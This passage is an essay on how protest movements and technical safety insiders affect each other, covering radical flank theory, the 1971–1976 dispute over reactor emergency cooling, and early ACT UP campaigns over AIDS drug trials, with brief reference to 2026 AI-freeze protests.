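# How protest movements and technical safety researchers influence each other

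## Insiders, outsiders and the radical flank

People who study a technology's dangers from inside its institutions often share a cause with people who protest against it in the street. Some reactor engineers shared a cause with the campaign against nuclear power, and medical researchers did with AIDS activists. Climate scientists share one with blockaders, and AI safety researchers now share one with groups that want AI development frozen. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied one part of this relationship, how a movement's most extreme members affect its respectable ones, and they still disagree about whether the effect helps or hurts.

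On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who led the stress-testing of safety methods at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. A new American nonprofit, Irreplaceable, was organising a walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI. Its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, reprinted Hubinger's sentence under the line "In their own words". On the day, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and others rallied across 50 American cities and campuses.

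Hubinger is an insider, someone who works on a technology's safety from within a laboratory, company, university or regulator and relies on expertise and access. The people outside OpenAI's office are outsiders, who seek change from beyond those institutions through protest, campaigning or litigation. Insiders usually have a technical safety agenda, the specific research, tests, standards and rules that a field's safety experts propose. Such an agenda can include a rule that a reactor's emergency cooling must pass a test before the plant runs, or that independent testers must examine an AI model before its release, but not a demand to shut down the whole industry, even one based on the same evidence.

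Within a movement, a moderate group uses conventional, widely accepted tactics, while a radical flank is a group whose tactics or demands are clearly more extreme than those of the others. Insiders are often moderates and outsiders are often radicals, but plenty of outsiders only write to their representatives, and insiders can hold alarming views, as Hubinger's estimate shows.

### What the two sides exchange

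Claims and evidence pass most easily between researchers and protest movements because copying them takes no effort. Irreplaceable could reprint Hubinger's estimate without Hubinger joining the campaign. Hubinger had marked the figure as a personal view, but the campaign's page uses it to support the line "The people building AI say it could kill us all."

Some insiders also become outsiders. Jacob Coxon, who is quoted on the same page, had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly.

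The main thing outsiders can offer is pressure on decision-makers. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that in November 2026 a protester using the name Elliot Callender was entering a fifth day without food outside Anthropic's headquarters, to make the company stop work on AI that improves itself.

Insiders and outsiders affect each other's reputations whether they want to or not. At the 1976 Republican convention, a small task force of women was lobbying the party from within. The National Organization for Women (NOW), a large feminist group, left on request because it had a reputation there as "pinko" and its presence would have tainted the task force's work, Freeman (1978) recalled.

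### Jo Freeman and the women's movement

Jo Freeman, an American political scientist and feminist organiser, brought the term "radical flank" into use. In her book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975), she applied it to revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Schock summarise her argument that lesbian and socialist feminists raised the bargaining power of reform organisations such as NOW by pushing for more than the mainstream would attempt. In Freeman's usage, these groups counted as radical because of their goals, whether or not they destroyed property.

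Three years later Freeman described more fully how insiders and outsiders affect each other. A new group, she wrote, makes demands on an institution by confrontation or by infiltration, and each tactic depends on the other. The civil rights and anti-war movements used confrontation, and succeeded only once they had supporters on the inside. Women's groups had mostly relied on infiltration, and the women inside got results only because of many small confrontations and the threat of larger ones.

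Her evidence was a comparison of the two party conventions of 1976, which she covered as a journalist. Both had a women's task force working inside. The Democrats also had NOW and a caucus of several hundred women, who insisted that the negotiators answer to them. The insiders wanted a rule that every delegation from 1980 on be half female. They had enough committee votes to force a public fight over it, but knew from polling the delegations that they would lose. Jimmy Carter's campaign negotiated anyway because it wanted to avoid a public quarrel. The women accepted a compromise, but voted to demand the rule for 1980 if the party had not reached equality by 1978. At the Republican convention, a clique of five friends ran the task force and answered to nobody. They pursued one issue, keeping the Equal Rights Amendment in the platform, and it was the only women's issue that President Ford's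 campaign already supported.

Two conventions are weak evidence, and Freeman acknowledged how much they differed. "Special interest group" was an insult among Republicans, so a noisy caucus might have won nothing at their convention. Still, the comparison suggests that outsiders can hold insiders accountable, a role that the phrase "radical flank" doesn't capture.

### Herbert Haines and the money

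The sociologist Herbert Haines made the idea measurable, first in a 1984 article and then in his book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book, he argued that growing radicalism helped the moderate civil rights organisations, whereas many people held that militant Black activists had hurt them by provoking a white backlash.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes how Haines tested whether radicals help or hurt moderates. He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund that the NAACP had founded, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He collected data on their "exogenous income" from 1952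 to 1970, meaning the money they received from outside individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. As radicalism grows, the moderates' outside income should rise if radicals help them and fall if radicals hurt them.

The moderate groups' outside income climbed from 1957 on, and the whole movement's income jumped in the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE lost funding after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors, faced with a radical alternative, chose to back organisations they had once thought radical. He interpreted the laws of the period the same way. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and Congress passed both acts during a racial crisis.

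These findings make it hard to believe that radicalism simply wrecked the moderates' finances, but they are much weaker evidence that the radicals caused the gains.

Morgan points out that 46 percent of the outside income data is estimated or missing. The gaps are worst for CORE and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which would not open their full accounts, while the moderates' figures are fairly complete. The rise in outside income is therefore probably genuine, but the comparison with the radical groups is less reliable. Haines's argument also relies on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as the threat that made moderates attractive, but neither is among the seven organisations.

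The moderates' income began to climb in 1957, three years before the founding of SNCC, the most radical group in the series. The Panthers formed in October 1966, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had passed. SNCC therefore cannot have started the rise in income, and the Panthers cannot have helped pass those laws, though other unrest came early enough to matter.

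Even if radicalism and moderate success grew at exactly the same time, that would not show that radicalism caused the success. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, explain how causation can run the other way. A radical group that sees a moderate rival winning attention and support may escalate as a last resort, to stand out. Both would then grow, with the moderate success coming first. A third factor could also drive both. Mass protest by ordinary, nonviolent people made civil rights the country's leading domestic issue, and that alone could have prompted both the donations and the militancy.

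Jenkins and Eckert's (1986) research on the same movement, which combined newspaper reports of protest with funding records, fits that last reading fairly well. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, they found that mobilisation came before the outside money, that the money went mostly to moderate groups, and that it dwindled after 1973, once disruption had died down. Disruption seems to have attracted the funding, but those data do not show whether the radical part of the disruption did so.

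Jenkins and Eckert found that funding "channeled" organisations in more moderate directions, though some donors knowingly backed militants. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a substantial change in the NAACP's agenda early in the twentieth century to the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. A safety institute whose budget doubles while a donor rewrites its research plan may likewise have lost control of its agenda.

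Donors and voters can react to the same riot in opposite ways. Omar Wasow's 2015 study of thousands of American counties, which Chenoweth and Schock report, found that nearness to violent protest in the 1960s and 1970s led more voters to choose Republicans, while frequent nonviolent protest led voters towards the Democrats. William Gamson's earlier study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945 found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was active alongside them. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, from 1900 to 2006, to topple a government or win independence. Armed groups active at the same time brought those campaigns no general benefit, and seem to have hurt them indirectly by keeping ordinary people at home. Armed rebellion is very different from a sit-in at a laboratory, so this last result is weak evidence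 about the effects of milder radicals.

### Contrast and guilt by association

A radical flank effect is positive when radicals cause moderates to gain support, funding or access, and negative when they cause moderates to lose it. Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects*, a later encyclopedia entry, that outside audiences decide who counts as radical by how much legitimacy they grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics.

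A radical group can change how that audience sees a moderate one in two opposite ways. In the contrast effect, the radical group becomes the standard of comparison. Someone who has just read about activists throwing blood at delivery trucks then sees a group that sings outside a factory farm as mild, identifies with it more, and supports it more. In guilt by association, the observer puts both groups in the same category and judges the singers by the blood-throwing. Simpson and colleagues found the contrast effect in two survey experiments with members of the public.

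The effect of a radical flank depends on whether the audience tells moderates and radicals apart. Moderates can encourage the distinction by disowning the radicals. The sociologists McCammon, Bergner and Arch found in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) that women campaigning for an equal rights amendment in Texas between the late 1950s and the early 1970s did this publicly, and that the conflict helped them win over politicians. Opponents can blur the distinction by linking moderates to radicals at every opportunity. Technical experts may have more to lose from this than the groups in these studies. The NAACP was openly a campaigning organization, whereas an engineer's influence over a regulator depends on seeming impartial. A photograph at a radical group's rally could damage that influence even if the engineer's proposals stay the same. This is a conjecture that nobody in this literature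 has tested.

These two mechanisms don't explain every effect radicals have on moderates. Radicals can create a crisis that officials end by conceding something to the moderates, whatever the officials think of them. They can also provoke repression of the whole movement, which harms moderates even if nobody's opinion of them changes.

### Tactics and demands

A protest group can be radical in its tactics, such as blockades, property damage or violence, or in its demands, such as a total ban. Chenoweth and Schock also include rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. The distinction between tactics and demands matters a great deal for AI. A lawful walkout for a freeze on AI uses an ordinary tactic to make a very large demand, while someone could smash a window in support of a modest reporting rule.

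Most historical cases, including SNCC's, combine radical tactics with radical demands, so they cannot show which one had the effect. Studies that separate the two have reached different results. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group and radical demands mostly did not. *A Radical Demand Effect* (2015), a study of how seven American states came to let married women own property, found instead that radical demands helped the moderate cause. Women were also asking for the vote or a broad equal rights law. Lawmakers found those demands threatening, saw property reform as moderate by comparison, and granted it partly to steer women away from the other demands.

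The results may differ because the audiences do. Survey respondents form an impression of a group, and blood on a truck makes a strong one, while legislators are bargaining and weigh a demand against the alternatives. But the reform passed in all seven states studied. Without states where women made the same large demands and got nothing, the study cannot be used to estimate how often the tactic fails.

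### What would count as influence on policymakers

Public sympathy is easy to poll, but it is only one route to a law. Judging whether protest broadened or discredited a technical safety agenda among policymakers requires looking at what they did. Five kinds of evidence are available in most cases.

| Evidence | Signs of broadening | Signs of discrediting |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials invite safety experts to hearings, committees or posts that used to exclude them | Officials stop consulting experts, or make them disown protesters first |
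| Bills and rules | A bill, regulation or licence condition contains a measure the experts had proposed | Sponsors drop such a measure and blame the protests |
| Funding | Public money for the experts' research or tests rises | Money falls, or arrives with conditions that change the agenda |
| Wording | Officials adopt the experts' terms and treat the danger as real | Officials use the same hostile labels for experts and radicals |
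| Repression | A crackdown looks excessive and wins the movement allies in office | Arrests, surveillance or new police powers reach moderates and experts |

The agenda in question has to be the technical one. If protesters demand a ban and a sympathetic senator introduces one, the protesters have gained a hearing for their own demand. That doesn't show that the experts' tests and standards gained anything, and they could lose support if legislators come to see testing as a weak substitute for a ban.

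Each sign must also be traced to a cause, which raises Haines's difficulty again. A bill that appears a month after a blockade is weak evidence of the protest's influence, because bills take longer than that to write and the sponsor may have started earlier. The evidence is stronger if an official gave the protest as a reason, especially in a private record rather than a speech, or if a comparable legislature without protests did not take up the same proposal. Accidents, elections and scientific discoveries are the usual rival explanations.

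The same protest can have both positive and negative effects. For example, experts may gain seats on a committee in the same year that police gain powers over marchers. It would be a mistake to treat these as a net effect of zero. Chenoweth and Schock warn that "no effect" across many cases may conceal strong effects in opposite directions.

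## Reactor safety engineers and the campaign against nuclear power, 1971–1976

The American argument over reactor safety started inside the government, well before a national movement against nuclear power existed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. From the early 1960s its own expert advisers asked it to test the equipment meant to keep a damaged reactor from melting, with little success. In 1971 a small group of scientists in Massachusetts took the same question to the press and to licensing hearings. The AEC opened its safety policy to public questioning and tightened its rules before it was abolished in January 1975. It is hard to establish how much of this the outsiders caused.

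### Why engineers doubted the emergency cooling

In a reactor, water flows past thin metal tubes of uranium fuel and carries away the heat. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt. An emergency core cooling system is backup equipment that rapidly feeds fresh water into the core before that happens.

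Until the mid-1960s, engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) counted on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. Manufacturers then built larger reactors without enlarging the containment in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that molten fuel could break out of the building if the emergency cooling failed. From then on, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, protecting the public depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

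Nobody had tested such a system under the conditions of a major accident. The AEC had hoped to have a test reactor in Idaho by 1965, but by early 1970 it did not expect the main experiments until late 1974. The historian J. Samuel Walker, in his NRC-sponsored history *Containing the Atom* (1992), attributes the delay to a weak contractor, a redesign, strict quality standards and a tight budget. The AEC also gave priority to the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and cut research on ordinary reactors from more than $30 million a year to about $23 million. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviewed the AEC's licensing decisions, complained throughout.

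In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real plant. It had one cooling loop where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But the researchers had not predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the calculations engineers used for real plants.

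Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that after a loss of coolant, the tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, might swell by more than 100 percent and block the flow of water. Industry experiments had put the maximum at 60 percent. Manufacturers also said that the cladding would survive temperatures up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core collapses, water cannot circulate through it.

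### From a withheld result to a public hearing

The AEC withheld the Idaho results even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer in Congress. Two members heard about them on a visit to the Idaho site. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then wrote to the committee, and on 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Seaborg also asked the White House budget office to restore money for safety research, and got $2 million.

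On 19 June the AEC issued interim rules, before its task force had finished studying the problem. Plant owners now had to show that after a pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees, that it would cool before turning brittle, and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. Some plants would have to run at lower power. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It wanted an answer ready for a congressional hearing three days later and for its licensing boards, the three-member panels that ruled on individual plants.

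The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) attacked the rules within weeks. Faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had founded it in the late 1960s to oppose the military misuse of science. It had two or three hundred members, but Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, a former Harvard graduate student in economics, did most of the nuclear work. UCS had already joined the licensing case over the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In a July 1971 report, it said that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a moratorium on new operating licences. Walker notes that the report contained no new information. But it explained the problem in terms that reporters could use, and network television covered it.

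Some insiders had milder doubts of the same kind. William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not trust the 2,300-degree limit to prevent brittleness in all conditions. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point II, a reactor north of New York City, announced that it lacked the information to grant a licence. Opponents of any other plant could now raise the same objection. The AEC decided to hold a single national hearing so that the question would not delay plants one by one.

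The outsiders' influence came from the licensing process. Citizens could intervene in cases, and a board with doubts could keep a finished plant from opening. Utilities and Congress were meanwhile pressing the AEC to license plants faster.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearing opened on 27 January 1972 before a board of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) lists the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities acting together, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Myron Cherry, the Chicago lawyer who represented the coalition, later called himself "absolutely fantastic at asking questions." The citizens' groups supplied the legal standing, and the scientists from UCS, the coalition's technical arm, knew what to ask.

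Ford and Kendall wrote that no earlier hearing had let the public investigate the AEC's safety policy or how it had made its decisions. At this one, the intervenors could ask why the AEC had chosen a limit of 2,300 degrees and who had objected. Laboratory researchers who had expressed doubts in internal letters now answered questions about those doubts as witnesses.

Journalists publicised these doubts. The notes to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* list five articles that Robert Gillette wrote for *Science* in 1972, including "At the AEC the Way of the Dissenter Is Hard" and "The Roots of Dissent". Press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who wanted strict standards and had halted research that cast doubt on the cooling systems. The NRC's official history, *No Undue Risk*, leaves open whether the AEC meddled with research. It confirms that safety research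 had to compete for money with more popular development programmes, and that the staff struggled to write well-supported rules without that research.

Campaigners then used the insiders' doubts as evidence, much as the organisers of the 2026 walkout later used Hubinger's estimate. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was a plaintiff in a suit to stop plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim rules. The complaint cited the AEC's own advisory committee and the heads of its cooling research programme as believing the rules were inadequate (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

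The sessions ended in July 1973 after producing 20,000 pages of oral testimony and about as many of documents. The final rule, issued at the end of that year, lowered the temperature ceiling from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees. It also limited how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidise, which depends on time as well as temperature. According to the NRC, some manufacturers had to make significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the upgrades.

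Outside experts gave each side some support. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a study by the American Physical Society, which reported that many reactor designers, if not most, thought the new rule was too conservative. But the study also reported that no existing computer code could adequately describe how water would flow in a reactor under abnormal conditions. UCS had complained about those codes since 1971.

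### Nader and the harder demand

Kendall and Ford thought that the press was still neglecting the subject, and in November 1972 they asked Nader, who had become famous by campaigning for safer cars, to join them. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004) describes how the alliance changed. At a joint press conference in January 1973, the three called for a halt to plants in the early stages of construction and for other plants to reduce power by up to 50 percent until the safety problems were solved. By November 1974 Nader wanted all construction stopped and existing plants shut as quickly as possible. He organised a conference of 750 activists in Washington that month, where the audience groaned when Kendall said that sharp restrictions and a gradual phase-out would be better than an immediate moratorium.

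By then Nader was making more radical demands than UCS, though he used ordinary tactics such as press conferences. The alliance gave UCS publicity that, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Industry*, Kendall and Ford could not have achieved on their own. A 1975 Harris poll found 63 percent of Americans in favour of more nuclear power, but support for particular plants was substantially weaker if Nader opposed them. Nader was therefore probably an asset to a safety campaign with the general public.

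The campaign seems to have alienated some technical people. Ian Forbes, who had co-written a 1971 UCS critique of the cooling rules, decided by 1974 that the AEC had settled the issue. He became a vocal supporter of nuclear power and accused Nader and UCS of making "reasoned debate almost impossible". Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had criticised the AEC over fallout and reactor safety, came to think that Nader overstated the risks. In January 1975 Lapp and the physicist Hans Bethe released a statement by 34 scientists, including eleven Nobel laureates, who saw no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. Nader came to their press conference with a letter opposing rapid expansion from eight scientists, five of them laureates. UCS then sent 16,000 people a petition for a drastic reduction in new construction, and about 2,300 signed it. The American Nuclear Society, a body of nuclear professionals,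 responded with more than 32,000 signatures.

Nader cannot be blamed for that imbalance, since many of the signatories worked in the industry and would have backed it anyway. Forbes and Lapp are better evidence of his influence, because both had been critics. But Forbes had also concluded that the technical problem was solved, which would be reason enough to switch sides.

### Four engineers resign

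Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer, was the NRC's project manager for the Indian Point plants. He resigned publicly in January 1976, and the NRC's chairman first heard of it from Mike Wallace of CBS while filming an interview, according to an NRC press release (1976). Pollard called the plants "an accident waiting to happen", as *Time*'s *Weighing the Evidence* reported, and said that NRC managers disregarded the views of individual staff. His *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) used the NRC's own minimum design requirements as its standard. Its first example concerned the isolation of pipes that pass through the containment wall.

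On 2 February 1976, three managers at General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, resigned together: Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh. They had 54 years at the company between them, families to support and no immediate job prospects. Their reasons went well beyond technical safety. In his resignation letter (1976), Minor cited accidents, sabotage, waste and the prospect of an economy that ran on plutonium, and called both reactors and nuclear weapons a danger to all life. Like some of the researchers who left AI companies in 2026, the three went to the press at once. According to *Time*, they also announced that they would work full time for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power.

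Sixteen days later, the three General Electric engineers were due to appear with Pollard before the Joint Committee. Nader noted in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that John Pastore, the chairman who had invited them, had been the Senate's leading supporter of nuclear power for two decades. The engineers testified that defects in design, construction and operation together made an accident certain, and that only its time and place were unknown.

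### How the industry and the regulators answered

General Electric pointed out that it employed hundreds of nuclear engineers and had lost three. Charles Luce, chairman of Consolidated Edison, which had built Indian Point, replied to Pollard that the site had operated for twelve years without harming the public.

The NRC set up a task group to examine every subject that Pollard had raised. In a letter to a New York congressman, the NRC (1976) reported that the group had concluded each had received adequate consideration, and added that Pollard's points were "not new". It also said that the regulatory process was already considering the General Electric engineers' concerns adequately.

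The NRC had inherited a list of unresolved safety questions common to many reactors, so calling a problem "not new" could be a defence or an admission. It let plants run while staff worked through the list, as long as nobody judged the risk undue. The engineers and the regulators therefore largely agreed about which problems existed, but disagreed about whether a plant should operate in the meantime. In 1977 the NRC began comparing ten older reactors with the standards of the time, and found that many of the differences needed no action, while numerous others required changes to the hardware.

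The fuller defence was probabilistic risk assessment. Until then, regulators had required every plant to withstand the worst accident they considered credible, a sudden break in a large pipe. Risk assessors also estimate how likely each accident is. They list the sequences of failures that could release radiation, estimate the chance of each failure from operating records, and combine those chances. In an invented example, a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, this sequence would melt the core once in a million years. If the cooling actually fails half the time, it would do so once in 20,000 years, or fifty times as often. The estimated risk could therefore depend heavily on the disputed cooling tests.

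In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, in which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that a large release of radioactive material was very unlikely and that nuclear power was much less hazardous than other ways of producing energy. According to Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had already argued in a joint report that the AEC's version seriously underestimated the hazards of reactor accidents. Critics said that the team had too little data and had missed likely accidents. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary that compared nuclear power with other risks, but continued to endorse the main report.

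Rasmussen's team had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. In March 1979 a small leak and operator error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The critics were right that the headline number was unreliable, but the team had used the method they attacked to identify a hazard that received little attention in the argument over emergency cooling.

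### Proposition 15

The engineers' new cause, the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, went before California's voters on 8 June 1976 as Proposition 15. Its supporters had collected 400,000 signatures. The measure would have stopped new plants, cut the output of existing ones and eventually closed them, unless the state legislature was satisfied that certain conditions had been met, including proof that safety systems worked. It therefore took a demand from the technical safety agenda and made shutdown the penalty for not meeting it. In *Nuclear Power*, a pamphlet for the campaign, Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues (1976) presented the aim as slowing nuclear power and forcing the industry to deal with unresolved safety questions.

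Other supporters were less careful. One flyer said the country was already "irreversibly committed to one million deaths from nuclear radiation". Opponents said the measure would wreck the economy. The industry spent heavily, and scientists at Stanford gathered their colleagues' signatures for an advertisement against it.

Voters rejected Proposition 15 by two to one, and in November six other states rejected their own restrictions by wide margins. The resignations had made national news, but it is unknown whether they won or lost votes, because no one has separated their effect from the industry's spending or from fear of power shortages after the 1973 oil embargo.

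The engineers joined a campaign as they resigned, which made it easy to call them campaigners. That did not make their technical points wrong, and Pollard's could be checked against the NRC's own rules. New York's state energy office evaluated Pollard's allegations itself instead of relying on the NRC's evaluation (New York State Energy Office, 1977). But in his letter, Minor asked readers to accept a judgement about weapons and the future of the planet, on which his sixteen years in reactor instrumentation gave him no special authority.

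Days before the vote, California's legislature had passed a narrower law, still in force, that bars new nuclear plants until there is a solution for high-level radioactive waste. *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which worked with him, credits the initiative campaign with the law. The timing supports this, and so does the comparison with the women's property cases, in which lawmakers granted a smaller reform to head off a larger demand. The law is the clearest candidate in this story for a positive radical flank effect, but it dealt with waste, not with cooling systems or the operation of existing reactors.

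### What the alliance changed

The alliance had little to do with the first disclosure in 1971, which came when researchers in Idaho talked to visiting congressmen and the press publicized what they said. The intervenors' achievement was the hearing record, which exposed internal disagreement that the AEC did not want to publish.

The intervenors have a strong claim to some of the credit for the emergency cooling rules. Cooling tests had already failed, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote its interim rules before the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had published anything on the subject. The AEC's advisory committee had also asked for more research since the early 1960s. But the intervenors made it harder for the AEC to delay, which years of inside advice had not done, and the AEC spent substantially more on cooling research after the hearings. Later work also counts against UCS's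 most alarming claims. Walker, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian and so not a neutral judge, writes that the open questions about emergency cooling proved resolvable with time, money and effort.

The dispute over reactor safety was one of several causes of the AEC's end. In January 1975 Congress divided the agency into the NRC, which would only regulate, and a separate agency for energy research and development. Critics in the cooling dispute had asked for a regulator with no promotional duties, and the NRC acknowledges that concern about safety research contributed to the split. The AEC had also lost public trust in quarrels over radiation and over the hot water that plants discharged into rivers. President Nixon was already planning a major government reorganisation in the spring of 1971, before the hearings, and the oil embargo gave Congress another reason to want an energy agency.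 The new regulator did not satisfy the critics either, since Pollard resigned from it a year after it opened.

The alliance never won a national moratorium. In a June 1976 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans thought it important to build more nuclear plants, yet 40 percent wanted existing plants to cut back until stricter safety rules were in place. Stricter safety rules thus had much more public support than abolishing nuclear power.

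Mass civil disobedience began only later. In May 1977 about two thousand people demonstrated at the site of two proposed reactors in Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 who had occupied it. By then the cooling rule was more than three years old, so its history is evidence about the influence of lawyers, scientists and large demands, but not about the influence of radical tactics.

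## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials, 1987–1996

Mass civil disobedience came too late in the campaign against nuclear power to affect the rules on reactor cooling, but American AIDS activists used it from the beginning. Some of the protesters also learned enough statistics to argue with government officials about drug trials. Their best-known organisation, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), formed in New York in early 1987. Its main targets were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of the country's medical research. The sociologist Steven Epstein told the story in *Impure Science* (1996), using documents and interviews with activists, researchers and officials. He admitted to strong sympathies with the activists.

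### How a trial worked and why patients objected

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, gradually destroys helper T cells, which direct the body's defence against infection. People with AIDS die of illnesses that a healthy body would usually resist. To sell a drug against the virus, a company had to convince the FDA that it was safe and that it worked. Researchers first looked for a tolerable dose in a small Phase I trial. In the larger Phase II trial, they assigned patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know who had received which. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment, so if one group does much better, the drug is probably the reason.

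The FDA judged success by "clinical endpoints", which for AIDS meant death or a new serious infection. A trial could produce a result only after enough patients had fallen ill or died, and if the drug worked, most of those patients would be in the placebo group. Researchers also excluded people with unusual laboratory results and people who took, or had taken, other medicines, because a drug's effect is easier to see in a uniform group. Until 1986 they routinely barred women who could become pregnant.

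AZT, the first approved drug against HIV, went through this system quickly. Its main trial kept 137 people on a placebo for up to 24 weeks, and the FDA approved the drug in early 1987. Researchers then tested whether AZT also delayed AIDS in people who were infected but still well. This trial, called 019, gave 428 people a placebo. Researchers expected it to run for several years because the participants would take longer to fall ill.

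Patients saw trials as a route to treatment, often the only one, and some found ways to avoid the placebo. During the first AZT trial, patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. After the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, made the placebo bitter too, patients reportedly took their pills to chemists for analysis. Other participants pooled their pills so that everyone got some of the drug.

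This kind of cheating makes a trial slower as well as less reliable. Suppose that 10 percent of untreated patients fall ill during a trial and that the drug cuts this to 5 percent. If half the placebo group secretly takes the drug, that group's rate drops to 7.5 percent. This halves the gap between the groups, so the trial needs more than three times as many patients to detect it reliably. Blood tests suggested that few placebo patients were taking AZT, so the problem may have been smaller than rumoured.

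The exclusion rules caused as much anger as the placebos. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a viral eye infection, could not join a trial of one drug for the infection because he had already tried another. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to stay eligible.

### Protest and homework

By the end of 1988, ACT UP's New York chapter drew more than 150 people to its weekly meetings and had a budget of $300,000. In a survey of 413 members, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and 35 percent had done some postgraduate study. Members demanded "drugs into bodies" and at first blamed the FDA for keeping drugs from patients.

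On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay down holding mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about two hundred people. Before the protest, two of the activists, Jim Eigo and Mark Harrington, had helped write a 35-page handbook explaining to demonstrators how the agency approved drugs. When a small delegation met FDA officials two weeks later, it discussed about five of its forty demands. David Barr, a lawyer in the delegation, called the street protest "theater", but thought it had helped that the activists had shown their "firepower" before the meeting.

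The FDA had started making concessions before that day. In March 1987 it announced a category that let doctors request unapproved drugs for dying patients, although this mostly formalised its existing practice. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, told a hostile audience in Boston that patients could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Earlier protests probably contributed to that decision, but so did the "buyers clubs" that were already importing such drugs illegally. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal* were also pressing for looser drug regulation. Barr recalled that ACT UP worried about helping the conservatives but continued anyway.

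ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee worked out which trial rules were worth changing, which street protest could not do. Iris Long, a member who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the others, most of whom were beginners. Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. In early 1989 about fifty activists appeared before a federal committee on drug approval and dangled their watches to show that time was running out. The committee's chairman, the drug-trial expert Louis Lasagna, said the activists "must have read everything I ever wrote".

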